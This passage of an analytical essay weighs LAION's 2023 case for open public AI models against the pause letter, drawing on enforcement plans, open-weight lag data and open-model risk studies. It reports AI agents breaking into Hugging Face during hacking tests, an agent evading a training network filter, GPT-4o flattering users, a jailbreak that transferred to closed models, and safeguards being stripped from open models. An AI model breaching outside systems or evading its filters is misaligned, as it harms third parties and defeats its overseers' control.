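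In April 2023, nineteen past, current and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, signed a milder letter that did not mention a pause. Their terms went back to 1980. In the letter, which AAAI published, they asked governments to ensure that scientists had "sufficient resources to perform research on large-scale models", encourage good practice in risk assessment, regulate applications "insightfully" and stop criminal uses. They said companies should be transparent about their technology and find ways to give university researchers access to their models, resources and expertise.

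The AAAI leaders' request for resources is similar to LAION's, though they named no sum, machine or institution. Their request for access is quite different, because it would allow a company to keep its weights private and let selected outsiders study the model under agreed conditions, an arrangement usually called structured access. Researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without the company releasing the model to everyone.

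LAION's members had reasons to think structured access was not enough. Jitsev wanted scientists to be able to reproduce models, and access to a finished model would not allow that. LAION also warned that providers can change a model without telling their customers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's model in March may be unable to demonstrate it in June, and will not know whether the company fixed the flaw or only hid it. Structured access could address this problem if the agreement required companies to preserve old versions.

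Three of the nineteen signatories listed companies as their employers. Francesca Rossi, the serving president, worked at IBM, Manuela Veloso at JPMorgan's AI research group, and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. All of them signed in a personal capacity, but their proposal was much easier for a company like Microsoft to accept than LAION's, because it left the companies in charge of their models.

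The former presidents who signed included Thomas Dietterich, whose name also appears on the openPetition comment that backed the facility but criticised the petition.

### How much LeCun and Ng relied on openness

Two of the best-known opponents of the pause were Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Prize winner, and Andrew Ng, who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. LeCun had already had to deny signing the pause letter, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. On 7 April the two held an online discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat.

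Openness was a small part of their case. Ng argued mainly that a pause would delay the benefits of AI in areas such as education and health care. He also thought competing laboratories would never slow down voluntarily, and that a government ban would be worse still. LeCun compared a delay in research to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the empire's later intellectual decline. Both men believed human-level AI was decades away. LeCun said that trying to make it safe so early was like designing seat belts for a car that did not exist.

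LeCun mainly argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone, because research produces the knowledge that makes products safer. This principle is reasonable but does not clearly rule out the pause. Later in the discussion he said that OpenAI had stopped doing open research and was developing products, mostly for Microsoft. By his own account, a pause on OpenAI's next model would mostly have stopped product development, which he was more willing to regulate. He could still answer that a product endangers nobody until a company releases it. The signatories of the pause letter disagreed, since they wanted to stop the training itself.

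One of Ng's arguments works only for closed models, which run on a company's servers. He said that AI, unlike an escaped virus, could be stopped if it caused harm, because governments could order companies to shut down their servers. Governments cannot do that once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, so anyone who wants open models needs a different reassurance.

When someone in the audience asked why LeCun disagreed with his old friend Bengio, LeCun replied that they both opposed secret research, and called himself a very strong proponent of open research. He thought people resented OpenAI's secrecy partly because the company had built its products on ideas that researchers at Google, Meta and various universities had published.

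Another questioner asked LeCun and Ng whether they were concerned that only a few companies would be able to afford the most advanced models, which was the fear behind LAION's petition. LeCun said no. Ng was "a little bit" concerned, but thought that the market looked highly competitive. LeCun expected a pyramid of models, with a few very expensive ones at the top and many smaller, useful ones that would run on modest hardware, perhaps even on phones. If he was right, competition would soon have solved the problem that LAION's supercomputer was meant to solve. LAION would answer that the most expensive models most need independent study, and that cheaper ones do not help with that.

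Analytics India Magazine suggested that LeCun might agree with the petition, partly because he had supposedly called GPT-4 amazing and stressed the importance of building something better. VentureBeat had attributed a similar passage to LeCun, but Ng said it. LeCun thought that nobody would reach human-level intelligence just by enlarging models like GPT-4. He would probably have liked the open publication in LAION's plan, but it is hard to imagine him prioritizing 100,000 accelerators for copying GPT-4.

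Ng's position was closer to that of the AAAI leaders. He said that more safety research, transparency, auditing and public money for basic research would be constructive alternatives to a pause.

Both men had interests in the outcome. Meta competed with OpenAI and had recently given approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, a release that Ng praised. DeepLearning.AI sells courses to people who want to work in AI. These interests are a reason to check their arguments, though people with no commercial stake made several of the same ones.

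### Goertzel's decentralised alternative

Ben Goertzel, a cognitive scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, published his essay on 26 April. He wanted open and decentralised AGI projects to "move faster than Big Tech".

Goertzel argued that large language models cannot become AGI, however large they grow. He thought they recombine what is in their training data and cannot go far beyond it. A model trained only on music from before 1900, he wrote, might combine West African rhythms with classical harmony and produce some sort of polyrhythmic Mozart, but it would never invent jazz. He therefore considered the risks of such models fairly ordinary, such as false information and lost jobs. He also applied the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which requires anyone proposing a restriction to count the benefits it would forgo as well as the harms it would prevent. He concluded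 that the pause letter's signatories had not shown a danger clear enough to justify a restriction.

The weak point in Goertzel's argument is its first step. He was almost certain that GPT-5 or GPT-6 would still be unable to make sizable creative leaps, but neither model existed yet. He also accepted that an AGI capable of such leaps could probably devise horrifying new chemical weapons. If a language model turned out to be capable of such leaps, much of his essay would support the people asking for caution.

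Two of his arguments about delay are also in tension. He noted that about 130,000 people die of age-related diseases every day, or nearly 24 million over six months, and thought that even a slightly superhuman AGI could greatly reduce this number. But he also argued that pausing language models would not necessarily slow the path to AGI, and might even speed it up if the engineers moved to better methods. To the extent that this is true, the pause would not delay the medical benefits.

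LAION wanted elected institutions to oversee a central facility, but Goertzel thought that democratic states were slow and prone to deadlock. He preferred networks of computers with no central controller, owner or regulator. He admitted that decentralised systems can produce plenty of chaos and foolishness, citing the blockchain world. He proposed to fix this by designing better forms of online democracy, but he did not describe them in enough detail to show how a community could stop a member from doing something dangerous.

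He also argued that, under the present economic system, people produce most innovations for free or with government money, and large companies then take them over for the benefit of their shareholders. LAION should have answered this point, because its models would have been just as open to Microsoft and Google as to a small firm in Hamburg, and the large companies had the engineers, customers and data centres to make the most of them.

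Goertzel disclosed in the essay that he had a direct interest in its conclusion. He founded and led SingularityNET, a group of projects that was building the technology he recommended, including a decentralised AI platform and a network for sharing computing power.

### Wanting both a pause and public models

Holger Hoos, a German AI researcher, signed the pause letter and also wanted a CERN for AI. In *Europe must invest in AI*, a 2023 Humboldt Foundation interview, he said that researchers should use the six-month pause to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules those systems needed. He would have preferred a longer pause but thought it unrealistic. He thought the letter had already succeeded in starting a public debate.

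Hoos then made a case very similar to LAION's, arguing that Microsoft and Google were leading the field almost by themselves and that AI was too important to leave to industry. He wanted the EU to spend about €10 billion on a large AI centre open to researchers from around the world. It would develop language models that could compete with GPT-4, and small and medium-sized firms would no longer have to buy the technology from American companies. LAION had estimated only $1 billion to $5 billion for its supercomputer, but Hoos was proposing a whole research centre. He said fairly well-developed plans already existed, almost certainly meaning those of CLAIRE, the European research network he had co-founded. So, like Schuhmann and Goertzel, he was recommending his own project.

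Hoos expected "publicly developed and thus widely available" models, which leaves open whether anyone could download the weights, because a public body could offer a model widely through a website without releasing them.

He pointed to Airbus, which most experts once thought had no chance against Boeing, as evidence that Europe could catch up. But Airbus took about three decades to draw level, so the comparison also suggests that catching up could be slow.

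Hoos's position weakens LAION's claim that slowing down would harm both safety and progress. A new research centre takes years to build, so a six-month pause would hardly have delayed it. If the leading companies had actually stopped, the centre would have started slightly less far behind them. LAION's members doubted that the companies would stop, and this was their real disagreement with Hoos.

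Connor Leahy had moved from supporting open release towards supporting a pause. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that publishes open language models, and argued in 2021 for releasing models like GPT-3 because safety researchers needed access to the weights. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company with a policy of holding back findings that might speed up dangerous progress, and in 2023 he signed the pause letter.

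Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University and former AAAI president, signed both the pause letter and the AAAI letter. The letters did not conflict, because the AAAI leaders had taken no position on a pause. Selman wanted academics to have more resources for studying large models, and he also signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

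The table sets out the main positions as these people and groups stated them in 2022 and 2023.

| Who | Pause beyond GPT-4 | Openness | Public money | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Against | Open-source models and training data | Facility with 100,000 accelerators | Keep up the pace |
| Open Future | Against | Models and datasets open to scrutiny | Publicly funded AI development | No call to accelerate |
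| AAAI leaders | No position | Academic access to company models | Resources for research on large models | No call to accelerate |
| Andrew Ng | Against | More transparency and auditing | More funding for basic research | No slowdown |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Open research | No request | No slowdown |
| Ben Goertzel | Against | Open, decentralised AGI | No request | Faster than the large companies |
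| Emad Mostaque | For | Open models | No request | Six-month halt at the frontier |
| Holger Hoos | For | Widely available public models | European centre for €10 billion | Halt at the frontier while Europe invests |
| Bart Selman | For | Academic access to company models | Resources for research on large models | Six-month halt at the frontier |

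## The argument that a pause would hide AI development

LAION's members doubted that the leading companies would ever stop, so they argued in the petition that a pause would drive the most advanced work out of sight and leave the world in more danger than before.

### The argument step by step

LAION gave this argument a few lines and no examples. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. A pause binds only the developers who comply with it.
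2. Other companies and governments carry on, and nobody outside can see what they are doing.
3. Public researchers lose the ability to check the most advanced systems.
4. A pause therefore makes AI less safe.

Even if LAION's three premises are true, a pause would still prevent some risky work at the companies that complied. LAION's conclusion therefore depends on this gain being smaller than the loss from hidden work and weaker scrutiny, which LAION did not try to show. Somebody could accept all three premises and still want a pause, just as people support arms treaties knowing that a few countries will cheat.

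The wording on openPetition also differs from the one that Schuhmann and colleagues published on LAION's own site.

| | openPetition | LAION's site |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down is | "misguided" | "understandable but untenable" |
| Effect on safety and progress | "might be detrimental" | "will be detrimental" |
| Who advances in the dark | "obscure and potentially malicious" companies or states | Companies or states in general |
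| What a slowdown would impede | "AI development" | "public AI development" |

The version on LAION's site is more polite about the signatories but much more certain of the outcome. The openPetition version says only that a pause "might" do harm, which is true of almost any policy, so it gives little reason to reject a pause. The firmer claim on LAION's site would be a good reason, but LAION offered no evidence for it. The word "public" in the last row is odd, because the signatories had not asked public researchers to stop anything they could do at the time.

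Schuhmann called legislating a slowdown "a lost battle". He told Smith that governments would struggle to enforce a slowdown or checks on research. Whatever politicians decided, he said, companies like OpenAI would keep doing research, even if they could not release the result as a new model. That could plausibly happen under a ban on releases, but the signatories wanted to stop the training itself, which is harder to hide than an unreleased model because it ties up thousands of chips for months.

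Smith also asked whether answering powerful AI with more powerful AI was like fighting gun violence with more guns. Schuhmann replied that weapons are designed to cause damage, whereas AI models are "more like a magic wand", which most people would use well. This reply is hard to reconcile with the argument about secrecy. A few hidden developers are a strong reason to reject a pause only if a few people misusing AI could do great damage, and in that case they could do it with LAION's published models too.

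He then imagined an AI that could cure cancer within five years but carried a 0.001% chance of disaster, and asked how anyone should weigh the two. The answer depends heavily on the probability. Joscha Bach's 10% for AGI is ten thousand times higher, though both figures are guesses. The example also concerns withholding a cure altogether, while the signatories asked for a delay of at least six months. Schuhmann said a democratic process would have to settle the question, but he also said a democratic decision to slow down would not work.

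### How the Future of Life Institute hoped to enforce a pause

Urs Gasser, who studies technology governance at the Technical University of Munich and had no stake in LAION's plan, also said in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) that a worldwide moratorium would be "impossible to enforce". He thought six months was too short to implement the regulations the signatories wanted. But he did not predict that development would go underground. He wanted governments to ban a few unacceptable uses, such as autonomous weapons, and to manage the other risks with measures such as independent audits.

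The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and in its FAQ the Future of Life Institute gave reasons to expect compliance. It believed the companies wanted a pause but feared falling behind each other, so a joint commitment would relieve that pressure. It also thought six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It cited research on recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, as a precedent. Biologists halted experiments with it in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

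The Asilomar precedent is only partly encouraging. Many of the biologists involved depended on public grants, so their funders could insist on the rules, but no funding agency had similar power over OpenAI. However, training a model beyond GPT-4 took a huge amount of equipment, far more than the modest laboratory needed to splice DNA.

The institute built its enforcement plan on that second fact. The FAQ does not explain how anyone would verify a pause, but the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which appeared two weeks after LAION's petition opened, comes closer. Its authors proposed that governments should:

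- give developers access to large amounts of AI computing only after a comprehensive risk assessment;
- monitor how data centres in their territory use their computing power;
- regulate the chip supply chain so that firmware, the software built into a chip, can alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs;
- make chip suppliers and cloud companies check who their customers are.

This was a serious answer to LAION's first premise, but hardly any of the measures it described existed. The chip alerts, for example, were a researcher's proposal. The institute admitted that Chinese companies had already got around American export controls by training models on computing power rented from cloud providers. It accepted that governments might not manage everything within six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they worked on it.

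The plan was therefore circular, because governments needed monitoring to verify a pause, and the institute wanted the pause partly to give them time to build that monitoring. The first six months would have depended mostly on trust between a handful of companies. LAION was right that nobody could have guaranteed compliance in 2023, but the race would still have slowed if most of those companies had paused.

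### Who would have gone on in the dark

LAION's warning about obscure actors was not realistic in 2023. The institute's policy paper includes an estimate that OpenAI used about eight times as much computation for GPT-4 as Google used for Minerva, the next closest model. Only a few companies, and perhaps some governments, could have gone beyond GPT-4 within six months, and all of them were well known.

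A company could still have secretly trained a model during the pause, but it would have had to keep its engineers quiet and later explain where the model came from. GPT-4's training run took about three months, so releasing a much stronger model a few weeks after the pause would have exposed the violation. A military laboratory would not have this problem, because it never has to sell its models. LAION's warning about states is therefore harder to answer than its warning about companies.

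A more basic objection is that AI development was already hidden. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret without a pause, and the secrecy continued. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that no major company had committed to transparency about its training data.

LAION could reply that customers could at least test GPT-4 through OpenAI's website and API, while outsiders could not test a model that a company had trained in secret. This is true and is the best argument for the second premise. But outsiders cannot test any other model before its release either, and Epoch AI points out that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

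The events of 2023 did not test the prediction, because nobody paused. On 30 May, in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), the Future of Life Institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In September its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the companies were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". Schuhmann was therefore right to expect little of the companies. But his "lost battle" was over legislation, and no government passed a law for companies to obey or evade, so they had no reason to hide their work and continued it openly.

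### What public researchers stood to lose

LAION's third premise fits the pause letter worst. No public researcher could train a system more powerful than GPT-4, and the pause would have left everyone free to study GPT-4 or build an open copy of it. The policy paper estimated that only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe, and described that figure as probably too low. Six months without a more powerful model would have given such a small group a chance to catch up.

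The institute was not against public computing either. Advisers in Britain and the United States had called for national AI laboratories with shared computing for researchers, and the institute's policy paper proposed that, if governments built them, at least 25% of the resources should go to technical safety projects. LAION could have accepted a similar condition.

The timing further weakens the premise. A six-month pause would have ended in late September 2023, three months after LAION stopped collecting signatures and long before any government could have built the centre. This is partly why Holger Hoos could ask for both a pause and a European research centre.

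LAION's argument is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one, though its petition did not distinguish between the two. The pause letter's signatories asked for "at least" six months, and the Future of Life Institute's policy paper described a pause that would last until the laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody knew how to meet that standard, so the pause might have lasted for years. By then a public laboratory could have existed, and elected institutions would have made sure that it obeyed the rules, while a secretive company or a foreign army might have ignored them. Public researchers could then have fallen behind the people they were supposed to check.

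### Two companies that paused in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), some of them broke into Hugging Face, a donor to LAION. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

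On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

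OpenAI's rival Anthropic had also found that its models breached outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted its external hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI then announced a wider pause in September, after an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company stopped other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.

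These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of LAION's claim, that slowing down will drive development into secrecy. Both companies stopped some of their most advanced work and told the public. Outsiders also learned more than usual about OpenAI's systems in those weeks, because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. But METR investigated because of the attack, and might have done so without any pause.

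The 2026 pauses are a poor guide to what would happen under a moratorium. Each company decided for itself what to stop, for how long and when to announce it. A company forced by law to pause might have several reasons to cheat that a company pausing by choice does not have. Nobody outside the companies confirmed that they had stopped everything they said they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories to remedy this. The evidence also leaves out any other developer that paused or carried on in secret.

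The incidents also bear on LAION's unstated premise that hidden work would do more harm than a pause would prevent. Yann LeCun argued in 2023 for regulating products and leaving research alone. But the damage in July 2026 happened during testing, before the company had sold anything, so stopping some training and testing can prevent harm.

### How quickly others catch up

If only a few companies paused, the others would eventually catch up. The timing matters because the institute had relied on six months being too short for them to do so. Nobody can measure the progress of developers who work in secret, so the best available evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test.

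Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight models and the best models in the world with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which it would have matched the world's best model. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as a match if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the scoring. When the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

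Epoch expects the true gap to be larger, partly because companies keep some of their best closed models to themselves, and partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. Their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, since testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

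The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025.

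| Source | What it compared | Lag of the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

The last two rows are newer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since the best closed models reached the same score.

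The lag can widen suddenly when the leaders make a large jump. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A joint test with its American counterpart soon partly answered the question. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights, reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

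For 2023, the evidence mostly supports the institute. GPT-4 was a large jump. Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open-weight model that the French company Mistral released 13 months after GPT-4, scores 121 on Epoch's index against GPT-4's 126, although the margins of error overlap. Epoch's lenient test gives an average lag of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025, but the wait after a single jump can be much longer than the average.

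The institute's reply no longer works in 2026. The best open-weight developers are four to six months behind the leading American companies, so a six-month halt at those companies would let these developers roughly catch up if they kept up their pace. A pause would have to cover many more developers than the "very small pool" of 2023, several of them in China. This strengthens LAION's first premise, that a pause binds only those who comply. It supports the second much less, because these rivals publish their models for anyone to examine. A developer working in secret, as LAION feared, would release nothing and so would not appear in the table.

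A pause by the leading laboratories might also slow their followers, who would have no new, stronger models to copy. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, though several of the laboratories deny it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* includes an estimate that Chinese models would lag by up to nine months if chip controls and new defences against distillation hold them back.

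According to the same article, the American government has tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, a practice the Future of Life Institute had identified as a loophole in 2023. The developer of GLM has reportedly postponed releases as a result. If that is right, governments can slow a developer down by controlling its access to computing, as the institute had hoped. A worldwide pause would be much harder, because the American government would have to accept the same limits on its own companies and persuade China to do the same.

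## The argument that open models are safer

LAION's members expected a pause to fail, and they also believed that openness makes AI safer, because more people can look for a model's flaws. In the petition, Schuhmann and colleagues predicted that academics and open-source enthusiasts would find and deal with risks "more rapidly and transparently". They separately argued that technologies like GPT-4 were "too powerful and significant" for a few companies to control.

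Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. A published model might be easier to misuse than one controlled by a single company and still be better for society.

### How outside scrutiny is supposed to work

According to the scrutiny argument, when developers publish a model's weights and training data, many outsiders study them and find flaws sooner than the developer's staff would alone, and everyone shares the fixes. LAION borrowed the idea from open-source software. Its *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), which introduces an open letter to the European Parliament, compares open models with Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read and correct. LAION called open source the "gold standard" for AI security because people around the world would detect vulnerabilities and fix them promptly.

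How much outsiders can study depends on what the developer publishes. With the weights, they can repeat each other's experiments without worrying that a company will withdraw the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that some research also needs the training data. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a model exaggerates a bias in its data, or whether it did well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Developers of open models rarely publish their data. LAION wanted the public laboratory to publish both weights and data, so its argument is stronger than the usual one for open weights.

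Open weights have led to some important findings. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) describes how researchers used the weights of two open models to develop an attack on their safeguards that also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The discovery exposed a weakness in all of these models, but it also gave attackers a new tool. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a less ambiguous example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) credits it with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

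Outsiders can find some flaws without the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and external testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI corrected the problem for all its customers by restoring the previous version. But this flaw was visible in ordinary conversation. Somebody looking for a flaw that appears only rarely, or for the cause of a flaw, would want much more access than a chat window provides.

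According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, open release makes it more likely that people will find harmful flaws, "though this is not guaranteed". Experts who could look for such flaws were also scarce in 2023, when very few people worked full-time on AI safety.

### Where the comparison with Linux breaks down

A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can usually identify the faulty lines, correct them and send the correction to everyone. But a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell just by looking at them which ones cause a particular behaviour.

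Seger and colleagues analysed this difference with a framework by the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe for judging whether publishing something helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, how many people join the search for solutions, how well the solutions work and how easily they spread. The table lists the main contrasts.

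| | Open-source software | Highly capable open models |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find the flaw anyway? | Probably, because flaws are easy to find | Less often, because the weights reveal much that they could not easily discover |
| Can defenders fix it? | Usually easily and completely | Often slowly, expensively and only in part |
| Does the fix reach users? | Easily, through automatic updates | Only if users choose to install it |

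The last row makes software look better than it is. Seger and colleagues admit elsewhere in the paper that people who build on open-source software often fail to install its updates. Their more convincing argument is that a software update usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes something the user could do before. This gives people who make nude art with an image generator a reason to keep the old version, and it gives criminals a stronger reason to do so.

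Publishing weights is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update with its release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. At the time they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If somebody found a serious flaw, OpenAI could publish a better version and Hugging Face could take down the old one, which would stop many casual users, but neither could do anything about the existing copies.

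The flaw can also be deliberate, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, but people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

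Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept most of these points, even though some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, and have an interest in defending open weights. They write that once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer see how people use it, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. But they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes people more likely to lose control of AI, and left that risk out of their framework.

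They also argue that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse the largest open models, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This was less true of the smaller models of 2023. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could run it on two GPUs rented for about $4 an hour. Publishing a model spares its users the cost of training, which is the most expensive obstacle, even when some others remain.

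### What happened to LAION-5B

LAION's image dataset is a good test of the scrutiny argument, because LAION published the data and an outsider found a serious flaw in it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of the internet, reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The suspected entries were about one in every 1.8 million, but each picture of this kind is a record of a crime against a child. The dataset held only links, but people who downloaded the images to train a model could have had illegal material on their machines without knowing it.

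LAION withdrew LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, including all 1,008 that outsiders had confirmed. Anyone who still had the old dataset could compare it with the new one and delete the same entries.

Openness clearly helped here, because Thiel could search the dataset without LAION's permission and LAION could not have kept his findings to itself. Nobody outside OpenAI could have searched CLIP's private training data in the same way, and private datasets may be cleaner or worse than LAION's.

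However, LAION-5B had been public for more than a year and a half before Thiel's report, and developers had already trained models on it, including Stable Diffusion. A cleaned list could not change those models, and LAION could not make anyone delete an old copy. The case also exposes a problem with relying on volunteers, because looking for or keeping such images is a crime in most countries. Specialists working with child-protection groups had to do the search. LAION could have asked the same groups to check the links before publishing them, which would have been better.

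Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. It is unclear how much LAION-5B contributed to this, since an image generator can combine things it learned from separate, legal pictures. But the people who use these tools rely on the two properties of open weights that worry Seger and colleagues, which are that users can alter the model and that nobody can take it back.

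The first three steps of LAION's argument worked, although the third took a long time, and the fourth worked only for people who wanted the fix.

### The dispute over attackers, power and evidence

Seger and colleagues thought that open-source AI had done far more good than harm up to 2023, and that no existing model had crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. They worried about future models that might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They expected that publishing such models would help attackers more than defenders, and recommended that developers not publish some of them, "at least initially". They called this prediction tentative because the balance differs with each model and use, and defenders might find better methods.

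Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023. The essay began as a critical review of a proposal to license the most capable models. Howard (2023) argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will use it to cause harm. Regulators who insist on that guarantee therefore have to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The staff of a few companies would then have much more power than everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them.

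Howard expected people who wanted power to respond by stealing the weights, spending about $100 million on their own model, or seeking jobs where they could control one. He pointed out that most people are not criminals, and he preferred regulating harmful uses and letting the world's experts in cybersecurity and bioweapons use the full models to defend everyone else.

Howard's argument is strongest if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is the case he says concerns him most. But a few malicious people with the full model could also do the most damage in that case. He therefore disagrees with Seger and colleagues mostly about whether the well-meaning majority could stop the others in time. In cybersecurity this seems plausible, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair holes in their own systems. A new disease would be harder to stop, because even if scientists quickly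 designed a vaccine, they would still have to test it, make it and give it to millions of people.

Some of Howard's other claims have held up less well. He wrote that using a model can be harmful but developing one cannot. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, is as much a problem for this view as for LeCun's. Howard could reply that a test is a use, but then regulating only use would also mean regulating what happens inside the laboratories. He also thought it was pointless to try to keep models secret. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a company's closed weights as of December 2025, though its experts doubted that current security could stop the most capable thieves.

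Kapoor and colleagues looked for a way to settle the argument with evidence. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which means the harm a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

If a model only repeats facts about dangerous viruses that are already on Wikipedia, for example, its marginal risk is low even though the facts are alarming. The researchers set out six things that a good analysis should cover:

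1. the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. the risk that already exists without open models;
3. the defences that already exist;
4. evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this list to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six of them left something out. They said those studies were not necessarily wrong, but had not shown that open models increased the risk. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. But they considered the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made such images much easier to produce and had already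 caused harm.

This was better than arguing about whether open models are dangerous in general. It also helps explain why LAION and its critics didn't address each other's arguments, since Schuhmann was thinking of the many people who would use a model well, while his critics were thinking of specific ways a few people might misuse it.

Their judgement on software vulnerabilities is now out of date. In early 2024 they had found no evidence that criminals used open models to exploit them, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. AISI's tests showed that open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. This does not prove that the marginal risk is now high, because defenders have also gained better tools.

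Marginal risk also has a weakness as a basis for policy. Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so every developer can truthfully claim to have added very little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk of some disaster by 10%, the total risk would be about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), although no single release looked serious. Kapoor and colleagues themselves wrote that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh the risks against the benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

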